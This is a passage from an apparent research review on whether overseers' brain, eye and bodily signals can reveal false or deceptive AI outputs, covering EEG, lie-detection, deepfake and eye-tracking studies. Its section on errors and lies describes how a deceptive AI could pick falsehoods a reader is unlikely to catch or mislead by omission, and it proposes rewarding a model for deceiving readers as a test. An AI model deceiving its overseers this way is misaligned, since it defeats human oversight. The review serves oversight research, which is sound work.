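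To show that a sensor is better than an overseer's own trust rating, researchers need to compare both with an outcome that matters, such as whether the overseer catches the next planted error. Suppose overseers who rate their trust as high miss 30% of planted errors. If those whose sensors indicate distrust miss only 15%, and the others miss more than 30%, the sensor has provided information that the rating did not. None of the trust studies described here made this comparison.

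Even a sensor that passed this test would measure the overseer's attitude, which may be wrong. In the satellite experiment, the less reliable system was right 67% of the time. An overseer who distrusted all its classifications would have been wrong about two thirds of them, and an accurate distrust sensor would have shown strong distrust throughout. An overseer with good reason to distrust the system overall would still need to find out which third of the classifications were wrong.

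People's trust can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Rindfuss and colleagues had some versions of their system explain themselves in natural language and others in terse, robotic phrases, because they expected the style to affect trust. A model that tracks trust well would also track any effect of style. An AI could therefore lower the distrust reading by writing more warmly, without making fewer mistakes, and a truthful AI could raise it by writing awkwardly.

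A signal that the overseer is suspicious would not prove deceit, even if the output was false. The AI might have made an honest mistake, or the overseer might suspect a true sentence and overlook the false one next to it. The absence of suspicion would not be reassuring either, because people in the coding study who missed a silent defect were usually confident in their work.

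## Does the body react to lies and fakes that the person misses?

Some psychologists argue that people's bodies routinely react to lies they hear but fail to notice. The polygraph, the traditional lie detector, instead records the breathing, pulse and sweating of the person suspected of lying.

The clearest test would compare the body's reactions to falsehoods people accepted with its reactions to truths they accepted. If the reactions differ, the body has registered something the person missed. A difference between all falsehoods and all truths is weaker evidence, because it could come entirely from the falsehoods people recognised.

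### A theory of unconscious lie detection

People asked whether someone is lying are right about 54% of the time. They recognise 61% of truths but only 48% of lies, because they tend to believe what they hear. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, argue that people detect lies better than their answers suggest. Believing a lie can be dangerous, so evolution should have favoured an ability to detect lies. But accusing someone of lying is also risky, because the accusation may be wrong and even a correct one can ruin a friendship. According to their "tipping point" theory, a lie sets off a threat reaction in the listener's brain and body, but the listener becomes aware of the lie only when being deceived would do more harm than showing distrust.

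If the theory is right, a sensor might detect the overseer's bodily reaction to a lie while she still believes what she is reading. But the theory applies only when a lie comes with perceptible signs, such as an uncertain voice, pressed lips or a lack of detail. A written summary has no vocal or facial signs, and an AI can write invented details as fluently as true ones.

Ten Brinke and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats, was more active when people watched someone lie. They also cite a study in which people felt less comfortable and more suspicious after talking to a friend whom the researchers had told to lie, although they did no better than chance when asked directly whether the friend had lied.

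Street and Vadillo (2017), in a commentary on the theory, argue that these studies don't support it. In the imaging studies, participants knew they might see deception and had to judge whether they had seen it, and in some cases they were right every time. Their brain activity may simply have reflected that conscious judgement. In the study of friends, the researchers used a less sensitive scale for the direct question than for the indirect ones. Someone with a slight doubt might not express it on a coarse scale about lying but could on a finer scale about comfort.

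Street and Vadillo count only two of the cited studies as unambiguous evidence of unconscious lie detection. Other researchers failed to replicate one of them and found problems with the analysis of the other. Street and Vadillo also object that the theory lacks a definition of "unconscious". Under the theory, for example, people who feel socially excluded should catch more lies, but they could do so by consciously paying more attention.

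For an employer considering sensors, it would be enough that a reaction occurred when an overseer accepted a falsehood and not when she accepted a truth. The employer might not care whether the reaction was strictly unconscious.

### Narrowed blood vessels and cold fingers

Threats tend to narrow the blood vessels near the skin, so less warm blood reaches the fingertips. If lies are threatening, people who watch a liar should have narrower blood vessels and colder fingers than people who watch someone telling the truth.

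Supporters of the theory published five experiments on this idea in 2019. In the first, 48 people showed more bodily arousal and narrower blood vessels while watching people lie about real crimes than while watching people tell the truth. Lies about mock crimes had no such effect. The second repeated the result with 169 people. In the third, 71 people reacted more strongly to game-show contestants who lied about whether they would cooperate in a high-stakes game than to those who told the truth.

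These results fit the theory, because someone with a lot to lose may show more signs of lying. But researchers can't randomly assign people to commit crimes and lie about them, and the game-show contestants decided for themselves whether to lie. So the liars and truth-tellers may have differed in other ways, and observers may have reacted to an unsettling manner or a disturbing story rather than to the lie.

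The last two experiments tested training. In one, with 428 people, those trained to pay attention to their own bodily signals became better at detecting lies than a control group. The final experiment, with 354 people, produced the same result and added a group that received bogus training. Comparison with that group suggested that self-focus alone did not explain the improvement. If the result holds up, it is a reason to teach overseers to notice their own reactions, which doesn't require a sensor.

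Experiments on finger temperature have been less encouraging. *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments* (Van ’t Veer, Gallucci and colleagues, 2015) is a registered report, so reviewers approved the hypotheses and analysis before the researchers collected the data. This makes it harder to find a pattern in the results and then present it as the prediction.

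The final analysis included 155 people, each with a small thermometer on one finger. After an eight-minute nature documentary, they watched two three-minute videos in which somebody lied or told the truth about their identity. They then rated how likeable and trustworthy each person was and said whether they thought the person was telling the truth. Before the last two videos, the researchers told them they would answer the same questions again, so they knew to look for lies.

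On average, participants' fingers cooled by about a tenth of a degree during a video, whether they were watching a liar or a truth-teller. Before the warning, their fingers were 0.101 °C colder after a truth-teller than after a liar, the opposite of the prediction. After the warning, they were 0.077 °C warmer after a truth-teller, as predicted. This reversal narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). Even if it is real, an employer couldn't tell whether colder fingers pointed to a lie or to the truth without knowing whether the overseer was already looking for lies.

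Finger temperature also didn't predict whether participants judged a person correctly, or even whether they believed the person. But participants rated liars about a third of a point lower than truth-tellers on seven-point scales of liking and trust, which Van ’t Veer and colleagues see as indirect lie detection. After the warning, however, participants said that 37% of the liars and 22% of the truth-tellers were lying, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people who consciously doubted the liars.

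In *Your lies don't leave me cold*, Rahal, Siebers and colleagues (2024) found neither effect. They used a thermal camera to measure the fingertip temperature of 95 people who watched videos of others lying or telling the truth about their relationships. Temperature did not differ significantly between lies and truths, and if anything rose slightly during lies. Participants liked and trusted the people they believed, even when those people were lying. The two studies share an author, so the negative result did not come only from outside critics.

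Supporters of the theory could reply that these lies were too trivial to be threatening, since mock-crime lies had no effect in their own experiments either. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for oversight, because an AI's false summary of a contract doesn't come with the face and voice of a person who fears being caught.

### When an average difference identifies nothing

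One of the two studies that Street and Vadillo singled out is a widely publicized 2014 experiment. Participants watched one suspect lie and another tell the truth during an interrogation. Asked later which was which, they were right 49.6% of the time. The researchers then flashed the suspects' faces too briefly for participants to notice, and after each face asked them to sort a word such as "deceitful" or "honest" into the category of lies or truths. Participants were slightly faster when the word matched the face, such as when "deceitful" followed the liar's face. The researchers concluded that people had unconsciously identified the liars.

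Franz and von Luxburg (2014) reanalysed the data in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* and found that participants responded 4.4 milliseconds faster on average when the word matched the face, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But a typical participant's response times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds, so a single fast response gives almost no information about whether the hidden face was the liar's.

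A short calculation shows how little. If two sets of readings follow normal curves with the same spread, the best rule is to place a cut-off halfway between their averages. The share of correct answers is then

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. Here *d* is 4.4/146.5, or 0.03, so accuracy is Φ(0.015), or 50.6%.

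On the real data, one of Franz and von Luxburg's classifiers was right 50.6% of the time and the other 49.3%. They also calculated an upper limit of 53.7% by choosing the best cut-off for each participant after seeing the answers, which no real detector could do. The 2014 experimenters had described 54% accuracy in people's conscious judgments as incompetence.

The average difference can be statistically significant because uncertainty about an average shrinks as researchers collect more data. With many responses from each of 66 people, that uncertainty was only about 2 milliseconds, less than half of the 4.4-millisecond difference. But more data does not make single responses less variable. To identify a liar with 90% accuracy from such a small difference, an analyst would need to average about 7,300 independent responses to the same face, and an overseer usually reads an output once.

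Ten Brinke and colleagues accepted in 2016 that the effects in this experiment were modest, but thought they justified further research. That is fair in psychology, where even a tiny difference can show that the brain has processed something. But a detector needs a difference that is large compared with the normal variation between readings. A difference of 0.1 °C in finger temperature could easily disappear in that variation, even if further experiments confirmed it.

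### Fake websites and voices

Research on fakes avoids one problem with lies, because researchers can closely copy a genuine website, voice or face and compare people's reactions to the original and the copy. *The Crux of Voice (In)Security* (Neupane, Saxena and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier studies in which people judged whether websites were genuine or phishing sites. People's brain activity differed between real and fake sites, but their answers hardly did. A classifier using fNIRS recordings reached an AUC of 0.76.

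This is the best classification result in the research on fakes covered here, but it doesn't show that the brain detects fakes that people miss. Participants were looking for fakes, and one of the brain-imaging comparisons was between sites they had called fake and sites they had called real. That comparison can show what the brain does when someone decides a site is fake, whether or not they are right.

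Neupane and colleagues expected to find similar differences for voices. They used software to make one person's speech sound like another's, and asked 20 people wearing fNIRS caps to identify the genuine speaker. The speakers included Oprah Winfrey, Morgan Freeman, and two people whose voices the participants had heard for only a minute.

Participants accepted 82% of the genuine recordings and 57% of the morphed ones. Their brain activity differed detectably between the original speaker's voice and another person's natural voice, but not between the original speaker's voice and a morphed version of it. The best classifier for distinguishing genuine from morphed voices scored about 56% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, which was not significantly better than guessing.

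Neupane and colleagues suggest that people may be biologically unable to tell such voices apart. But with only 20 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference, and the researchers acknowledge that a method other than fNIRS might detect one.

In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024) did find differences in how the brain responds to natural and cloned voices. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which can measure activity deep in the brain. Twenty-five people learned to recognise four speakers, then matched natural and cloned recordings to those speakers. They were right 87% of the time with natural voices and 69% with cloned ones. When they tried to identify a cloned speaker, their auditory cortex, which processes sound, was more active than with natural voices,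 and their nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, was less active.

However, nobody asked these participants whether a voice was fake. Accepting a clone as the speaker it imitated counted as a correct answer, so the 69% partly measures how well the clones fooled people. Participants also rated the clones as less natural, likeable and trustworthy than the real voices, so their brains may have been responding to differences they had noticed.

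The most direct test with voices is *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which measured both EEG and judgements in the same people. Thirty Mandarin speakers listened to 297 sentences and said whether a human or an AI had spoken each one. They then heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled as human or AI, and judged another 297 sentences.

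Before the training, Yang and colleagues found no difference in how listeners' EEG followed the changing loudness of human and AI speech. Afterwards, they found differences about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds after changes in the sound. The listeners did not get significantly better at telling the voices apart, although they became more inclined to answer "AI". The researchers conclude that the brain had adapted to differences that the listeners could not yet use.

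That may be right, but the experiment had no untrained group, so hearing hundreds of sentences could have produced the change without the training. The EEG differences appeared only in averages over many sentences. When the researchers trained a classifier to tell human from AI speech using the pattern across all the electrodes, its accuracy stayed around 50%.

### Faces that never existed

Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Are you for real?*, showed photographed faces and generated faces, some realistic and some less so, to 22 people wearing EEG caps. The images, mixed with pictures of cars and bedrooms, appeared at five or 20 a second, and participants only had to press a button when a circle in the middle of the screen turned red. The researchers tested their classifier on faces that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed just by recognising particular pictures.

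The classifier's accuracy at distinguishing realistic fakes from photographs peaked at 52.1%, about 200 milliseconds after the face appeared. For the less realistic fakes, it reached about 53%. These results were consistent enough across participants to show that the brain responded differently to the fakes, but the difference was too small to identify them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 faces are generated and a detector correctly classifies 52.1% of each kind. It would flag about 52 generated faces and 431 real ones, so 10.8% of the faces it flagged would be generated, compared with 10% of faces picked at random.

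Even this accuracy depended on a lot of training data. Each participant saw 18,000 images, with every picture repeated 20 times at each speed.

The EEG participants did not say which faces they thought were fake. Moshel and colleagues collected those judgments online from 200 other people, who saw each face for a fifth of a second. These people labelled 63% of the realistic fakes as fake, but also 69% of the real photographs. Because the judgments and EEG recordings came from different people, the study can't show that anyone's brain detected a fake that the same person mistook for a real face.

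Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, also measured brain responses and judgements in different people. They analysed the EEG of 26 people who looked at 220 photographs and 220 generated faces while watching for faces with a bluish tint. Averaged over many faces, the generated ones produced larger brain responses between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after a face appeared. A separate group of 25 students identified only 33% of the generated faces as artificial.

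The students mostly answered "real" whatever they saw, so that figure overstates how badly they were fooled. They called 38% of the photographs artificial, and their discrimination (d′) was slightly below zero, at about −0.13. Another 25 students, who didn't know that any of the faces were artificial, rated the generated ones as more attractive and more familiar. Proverbio and Dosaikina think these differences explain much of the brain response. If so, an attractive real face might produce the same response, and a detector based on it would wrongly flag that face as artificial.

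People's beliefs about a picture can also change their response to it. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people only real faces but told them that some were fake. Participants found smiles less positive when they were labelled fake, and their brain responses also differed. An overseer who suspects that a genuine image is fake could therefore produce a misleading signal.

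Results for one kind of artificial face may not apply to another. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports no convincing differences in averaged brain responses between real faces and either human-like robots or people in realistic masks. Moshel and colleagues and Proverbio and Dosaikina both used faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. People sometimes judge GAN faces to be real more often than they do photographs. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), people classified faces from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, as real less often than photographs.

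### Do brain recordings beat people's own answers?

These studies are usually interpreted to mean that the brain detects more than the person can report. Three of them allow a comparison between people's answers and those of a classifier that used brain recordings. The table gives the average of people's accuracy on genuine items and their accuracy on fakes, except for Yang and colleagues, where it gives the accuracy that an unbiased listener with the same d′ would achieve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

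| Study | Fakes | People's answers | Brain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neupane and colleagues | Morphed voices | 62% | 56% at best |
| Moshel and colleagues | Realistic generated faces | 47% | 52% at best |
| Yang and colleagues, before training | AI speech | 58% | About 50% |

The comparison is rough because the 56% is not strictly an accuracy and the face study used different people for the two measurements. But for both kinds of voice, people's answers were more informative than their brain recordings. The face classifier did better than people only because people were wrong more often than right. Reversing all their answers would have made them right 53% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier.

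The results of Yang and colleagues' experiment are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain detects fakes that the person misses. Before the training, listeners could already tell human from AI speech slightly better than chance, but the EEG analyses found no difference between their responses to the two. On present evidence, asking listeners whether a voice is fake works better than recording their EEG, though better sensors or classifiers might reverse this result.

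None of these face and voice studies compared the fakes people accepted with the genuine items they accepted. Yang and colleagues could in principle make this comparison with their data, because they recorded both EEG and a judgement for each sentence.

### A fake face is a different picture, but a false sentence may look the same

A generated face is physically different from a photograph, so the brain can respond to it differently without any hidden ability to detect deception. The same is true of cloned voices. Roswandowitz and colleagues measured seven acoustic features and found that the clones matched the real speakers in average pitch but differed in four other features, including timbre and speaking rate. The auditory cortex may therefore have responded more strongly to clones because of how they sounded. The experiment doesn't settle this. The researchers found no significant difference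 between responses to clones and real voices when participants listened for the words instead of the speaker, but they also couldn't show that the response depended on the task.

Moshel and colleagues tested this explanation by turning the faces upside down, which keeps the visual details but makes them harder to process as faces. At five images a second, the less realistic fakes remained distinguishable from photographs, but the realistic ones did not. Simple visual differences were therefore probably enough to distinguish the less realistic fakes. The realistic fakes' effect on the brain seems to have depended on how the features were arranged, which is still a physical property of the picture.

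A physical difference doesn't guarantee a measurable response, however. In Yang and colleagues' recordings, rapid changes in loudness, at roughly five to 12 a second, were stronger in human speech than in AI speech. Such differences were present in what listeners heard from the start, but the listeners' EEG did not reflect them until after the training. Software can also look for differences like these in the recording, without a listener.

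A false sentence need not differ from a true one in any comparable way. Suppose an AI's summary of a contract gives the notice period as 30 days when it is actually 60. The wrong number looks as normal and plausible as the right one would. The reader's brain can react to the error only if she remembers the correct figure, finds it in the contract, or knows something else that conflicts with the summary.

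Some errors look odd, such as a notice period of 3,000 days, and a reader's brain may well respond to those. But it could respond the same way to a surprising true statement. The studies of faces and voices therefore give little reason to expect a bodily reaction to a plausible false sentence. Answering the question requires experiments in which people read true and false text, including text written by an AI.

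## What do readers' brains and eyes show when an AI's output is false?

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recorded the EEG of 27 people while they read true and false sentences written by an AI. The false sentences contained hallucinations, which are fluent but incorrect statements.

The sentences came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can describe pictures. The researchers chose 60 of its descriptions that included a mistake and took one false and one true sentence from each. Some false sentences mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. Others got a detail wrong, such as the number of objects or how two objects related to each other.

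Participants looked at each picture for six seconds. After it disappeared, they read a sentence about it one word at a time, with each word shown for 750 milliseconds, while a 64-electrode cap recorded their EEG. They then pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the picture. They had therefore just seen everything they needed to spot a falsehood, which an overseer reading a contract summary often hasn't.

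On average, participants judged 84% of the 120 sentences correctly. They caught about 88% of the false ones, missing about seven each. The two percentages imply that they accepted only about 80% of the true ones.

### Four responses to a false word

Zhu and colleagues compared the averaged EEG after three kinds of word: false words that readers recognised as false, false words that they missed, and words in true sentences that they accepted. They examined four waves, named after their direction (negative or positive) and approximate timing in milliseconds. "Yes" in the table means the difference was statistically significant in at least one of seven scalp regions.

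| Wave | Milliseconds after the word | Usual interpretation | Larger for recognised falsehoods than for truths? | Larger for recognised than for missed falsehoods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100 | 50–120 | Early perception and attention | Yes | Yes |
| P200 | 120–280 | Attention to something that stands out | Yes | Yes |
| N400 | 280–550 | Working out what a word means in context | Yes | Not clearly |
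| P600 | 550–750 | Rechecking a sentence that doesn't fit | Yes | Yes |

Missed falsehoods did not differ significantly from accepted truths in any wave or region. This is the comparison that matters most for a sensor.

The N400, a brain response to words, depends on how well a word fits the reader's expectations. According to *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials dissociate general reading experience*, it is small when the context makes a word easy to process and large when it does not, although researchers disagree about which process it reflects. The N400 can therefore be large for a surprising true statement and small for a plausible false one. Language models are trained to produce words that are likely in their context, so their mistakes may often be plausible.

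Zhu and colleagues also suggest that readers may have registered the conflict subconsciously even when they answered wrongly, because the N400 did not differ significantly between recognised and missed falsehoods. The evidence for this is weak. The difference only just missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.057 in five of the seven regions. And if readers had registered the conflict, missed falsehoods should have produced a larger N400 than truths, but there was no sign of that (p was at least 0.67 in every region). The data are too imprecise to show where the response to missed falsehoods falls between the responses to truths and recognised falsehoods.

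### What the classifiers could and couldn't detect

The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish the groups using EEG from either single words or whole sentences. They tested the classifiers on new data from the same person and on people who were not in the training data. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three classifiers, where 0.5 is chance.

| Comparison | Words, same person | Words, new person | Sentences, same person | Sentences, new person |
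|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised falsehoods and accepted truths | 0.91–0.94 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed falsehoods and accepted truths | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Recognised and missed falsehoods | 0.49–0.55 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.47–0.50 |

The figures in the first row are very high, but that row includes only sentences that readers judged correctly. Their key presses alone would have separated the two kinds of sentence perfectly, with an AUC of 1, so the EEG could add information only in the second row, where readers had accepted both kinds. There it performed at or close to chance.

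Suppose an AI makes 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and a reader catches 88 of the false ones. She accepts the other 12, along with 720 of the 900 true statements. If an EEG alarm goes off for 10% of the statements she accepts, and the signal is no better than chance, it will flag about 73 statements, of which about one is false. Even with an AUC of 0.57, the highest in the second row, it would flag only about two of the 12 false statements.

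The alarm would also go off for most of the 88 falsehoods she had already rejected, so a test that counted those as successes would make the alarm look excellent.

### Could the experiment have missed a hidden reaction?

There were few falsehoods that readers missed, so the classifiers had little to learn from. A classifier trained on a single reader had about six examples. Training on 26 readers raised that to about 180, though these came from people whose brains respond somewhat differently.

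The third row of the table suggests that this was too few. The averaged EEG differed between recognised and missed falsehoods in three of the four waves, yet the classifiers couldn't tell the two apart. If the brain really responds to missed falsehoods as it does to truths, this should have been about as easy as the comparison in the first row. The classifiers probably failed for lack of data. The same may be true of the second row, so its AUCs are weaker evidence against a hidden reaction than they appear.

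The averaged responses are somewhat better evidence. Zhu and colleagues calculated that, with 27 people, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-to-large difference between missed falsehoods and accepted truths. Their conclusion that no difference of that size exists is too strong, because if one did exist, they had about a one-in-five chance of overlooking it.

But the smallest difference the study could detect would not be much use to an employer. Each reader's average for missed falsehoods came from only about seven sentences. If most of the variation is between one sentence and the next, a difference of that size in one wave would distinguish single missed falsehoods from accepted truths with only about 54% accuracy. A classifier that combined several waves might do better.

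Some missed falsehoods may also have produced no reaction because the reader had forgotten, or never noticed, the detail that the sentence got wrong.

Other features of the experiment probably made the EEG look more useful than it would be in real oversight. Everyone read the same 120 sentences, so even the tests on new people did not involve new text. The words appeared slowly and at known times, whereas an overseer reads at her own speed, skips words and goes back. The mistakes also came from a small model. A more capable one would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so readers would miss a larger share of them.

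Zhu and colleagues report that their EEG method detected hallucinations better than four software methods. Its AUC was 0.931, compared with 0.892 for the best software method, which used the model's confidence in its words. They attribute part of this advantage to averaging the EEG responses of 27 people. However, an employer who could have 27 people read every sentence could instead ask them whether it was true, and the majority would probably be right most of the time.

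### Gaze when people read AI-written text

Eye tracking would be easier to use at work than EEG, but most eye-tracking studies of AI-generated content compare it with human-made or authentic material. These comparisons can show whether people read AI text differently, but not whether they read false text differently.

*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants and found no gaze pattern that held across different kinds of content. In one study, people looked longer at AI-written subtitles than at professional ones. In another, they spent about as long on AI feedback as on a teacher's. When people looked longer, the reason was more often difficulty, uncertainty or checking than preference.

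*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real and fake news articles, some written by people and some by AI. Readers could barely tell which articles an AI had written, but classifiers trained on their gaze and physiological data could predict it. The classifiers were predicting authorship, though, not falsehood, and the signal may come from writing style. An overseer typically reads both true and false statements written by the same AI, so knowing that the AI wrote a statement doesn't help identify the false ones.

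Prajod and colleagues also cite studies in which readers' eyes rested longer on the text, and their pupils were wider, when news was fake than when it was real. These studies do compare true and false content, but the differences could come from stories that readers recognised as fake, or from fake stories being more surprising or harder to read.

In their own experiment, Prajod and colleagues found that a label changed how people read. They analysed data from 34 people who read news articles that an AI had edited or largely written. When the articles carried a one-line note about the AI's role, readers' eyes spent more time at rest on the page and made more jumps between fixations. A much longer note did not have this effect, so the extra looking wasn't just time spent reading the note. The researchers suggest that the short note left readers with an unanswered question. Pupil size and workload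 ratings did not change significantly. An overseer's gaze could therefore shift because a developer had added a label, even if the text's accuracy stayed the same.

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied whether the AI was right. They asked 54 people to judge 12 factual claims, each with supporting evidence. Four claims came with correct AI advice, four with incorrect advice and four with none. They prepared both kinds of advice in the same style and at about the same length, so readers couldn't spot the wrong advice by its form.

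Advice made people more confident whether or not it was right. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged 5.22 without advice, 5.93 with correct advice and 5.79 with incorrect advice, and the last two did not differ significantly. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78%, 77% and 82% respectively, probably because participants could read the evidence for themselves. They found the task slightly easier and their gaze was more efficient with correct advice than with incorrect advice.

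Sun and colleagues also tried to predict participants' confidence, workload and accuracy from their gaze. How gaze related to these outcomes depended on whether the advice was correct, incorrect or absent. One of their solutions was to train a separate model for each situation and choose the right one for each claim. That works in a laboratory, where the researchers know which advice is wrong. In a workplace, choosing the right model would require already knowing whether the AI was right, which would make the gaze data unnecessary.

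Gaze can also show whether readers look at the sources behind an answer. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to use a chatbot, a web search or both, and told all of them to verify what they found. The chatbot-only group finished fastest, trusted its tool most and reported the lowest workload. It also gave less attention to source evidence and made fewer attempts to cross-check. A workload sensor would probably have rated these students the most fit to judge, although they were checking the least.

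How much people look at sources also depends on where the sources are. In *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (Cho and Lim, 2026), 23 students read chatbot answers in four layouts. They noticed source cards above the answer almost immediately and bare web links last. They liked small source labels within the text best, but looked at them for about half as long as they looked at separate cards or panels. Cho and Lim think some of the extra time on cards and panels went into working out which source supported which sentence. The same viewing time could therefore indicate careful checking in one layout and confusion in another, so an employer who set a minimum viewing time would have to reset it whenever the developer redesigned the page.

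Gaze also differs between answers that people prefer and answers they don't. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, found this in 24 people who evaluated chatbot answers, and suggest using gaze data to train AI systems. But people can prefer a false answer, especially if it is clearer or more confidently worded than the true one.

### Reviewing code labelled as AI-written

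In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each section appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

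Participants looked longer at a section of code when it had the label. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex 25-line section, but almost nothing for very short ones. Participants' eye movements stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues treat short movements as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, and conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. Many participants had said they reviewed it more thoroughly. But movement length is only an indirect measure of thoroughness, and someone who reads a function twice at the same pace may well have checked it better.

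The researchers inserted faults into all four files but chose not to score whether participants found them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the extra time helped, or whether gaze differed between the faults participants caught and the ones they missed.

Knowing that an AI wrote the code may help reviewers. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which developers who did not know that an AI was involved were more likely to overlook logic flaws. Together with Khojah and colleagues' results, this suggests that labelling code as AI-written could prompt useful scrutiny, but no single experiment here links the label, reviewers' gaze and the faults they find.

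Tools for collecting such data are becoming cheaper. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer has looked at and for how long. It could point out a function that a reviewer had apparently never viewed, like the warnings that trainee air traffic monitors never looked at. It would not detect when a reviewer had looked at code but failed to understand it.

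People who keep looking back at an AI's answer may be relying on it rather than checking it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and recorded participants' clicks, scrolling and typing. People who absorbed more of the misinformation kept returning to the chatbot's answers throughout the task. Even when they hesitated at first and asked follow-up questions, they ended up trusting the answer. A sensor might have detected their hesitation, but its reading would not have indicated that the next reply would reassure them.

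### An error and a lie can be the same sentence

Zhu and colleagues call some hallucinations "deceptive", but the model that wrote them was not trying to mislead anyone. An AI makes an honest error when it gives a false answer because it misread something or never learned the correct answer. It deceives deliberately when it gives a false or misleading answer in order to make the overseer believe something untrue.

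A wrong notice period in a contract summary reads the same whether the AI misread the contract or hid the real period on purpose. The overseer has no sign of the AI's intention, so her brain and eyes can't respond to it.

But an overseer's beliefs about the AI's intentions may well affect the recordings. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports an EEG experiment in which 59 people read ironic remarks attributed to an AI or to a person. The P200 and P600 varied with how sincere they thought the AI was. An overseer who wrongly believed that an AI was manipulative might therefore respond differently to its honest errors, and one who trusted a deceptive AI might show no such difference when it deceived her.

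Deliberate deception is also likely to be harder to catch than error, because a deceptive AI can choose its falsehoods. Qwen's mistakes did not depend on what the reader was likely to remember, and readers caught 88 out of 100. A deceptive AI could lie only about details the reader was unlikely to remember. If the reader then caught only 40 out of 100, she would accept 60 falsehoods instead of 12. An alarm that performed at chance and flagged 10% of accepted statements would catch about six of those 60.

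An AI can deceive a reader without writing a false sentence, for example by describing nine clauses of a contract accurately and leaving out the tenth. Researchers could not time a P200 or an N400 to such an omission, because there is no word to measure from.

No published study appears to have recorded overseers' eyes, brains or bodies while a model was deliberately deceiving them. In the experiments above, the falsehoods were either a model's own mistakes or material that the researchers had made false. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) may come closest. An AI tried to persuade people while sensors recorded their heart rate and pupils, and in some conditions it secretly received those measurements and could adapt its arguments to them. But the researchers, not the AI, concealed its access to the data, and persuading people does not require telling them anything false.

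In a direct test, researchers could reward a model for getting a reader to accept falsehoods and let it choose which ones to tell. They would then compare the reader's responses to the lies she accepted with her responses to the truths and honest errors she accepted. If the model deceived well, she would miss far more than seven falsehoods, which would give the classifiers more examples to learn from.

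## Do the signals add anything to planted errors, timing and direct questions?

An employer can learn a lot about an overseer without any sensors. The review software can record how long she spends on each output and how often she rejects one. A tester can insert a faulty output and see whether she catches it, or a manager can ask her how sure she is. Sensors usually cost more and are more intrusive, so they are worth having only if they reveal something these methods miss.

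### Faster reviews and fewer rejections

Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve an AI agent's requests out of habit, may show up in ordinary records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that the overseer may spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. She may also reject less of the agent's work over time, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

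None of these signs is conclusive. Overseers would also reject fewer actions if the agent improved, and an overseer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the page open while she does something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it. They propose these signs without testing them on overseers of AI, but airport security offers a partial test.

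Baggage screeners judge X-ray images within seconds, and the equipment logs their decisions. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts fake images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags. Researchers therefore know that a screener should have stopped those bags.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed 22 screeners who worked for up to an hour at a time over four months. The longer a session lasted, the less time they spent on each bag and the fewer bags they rejected. But they found fewer of the fictitious threats only when they were also handling many bags a minute. At lower loads, the same changes would have worried an employer watching for approval fatigue, even though there was no detectable drop in the threats found.

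Detection can fall substantially under pressure. Buser and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez in which screeners who judged more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of the threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

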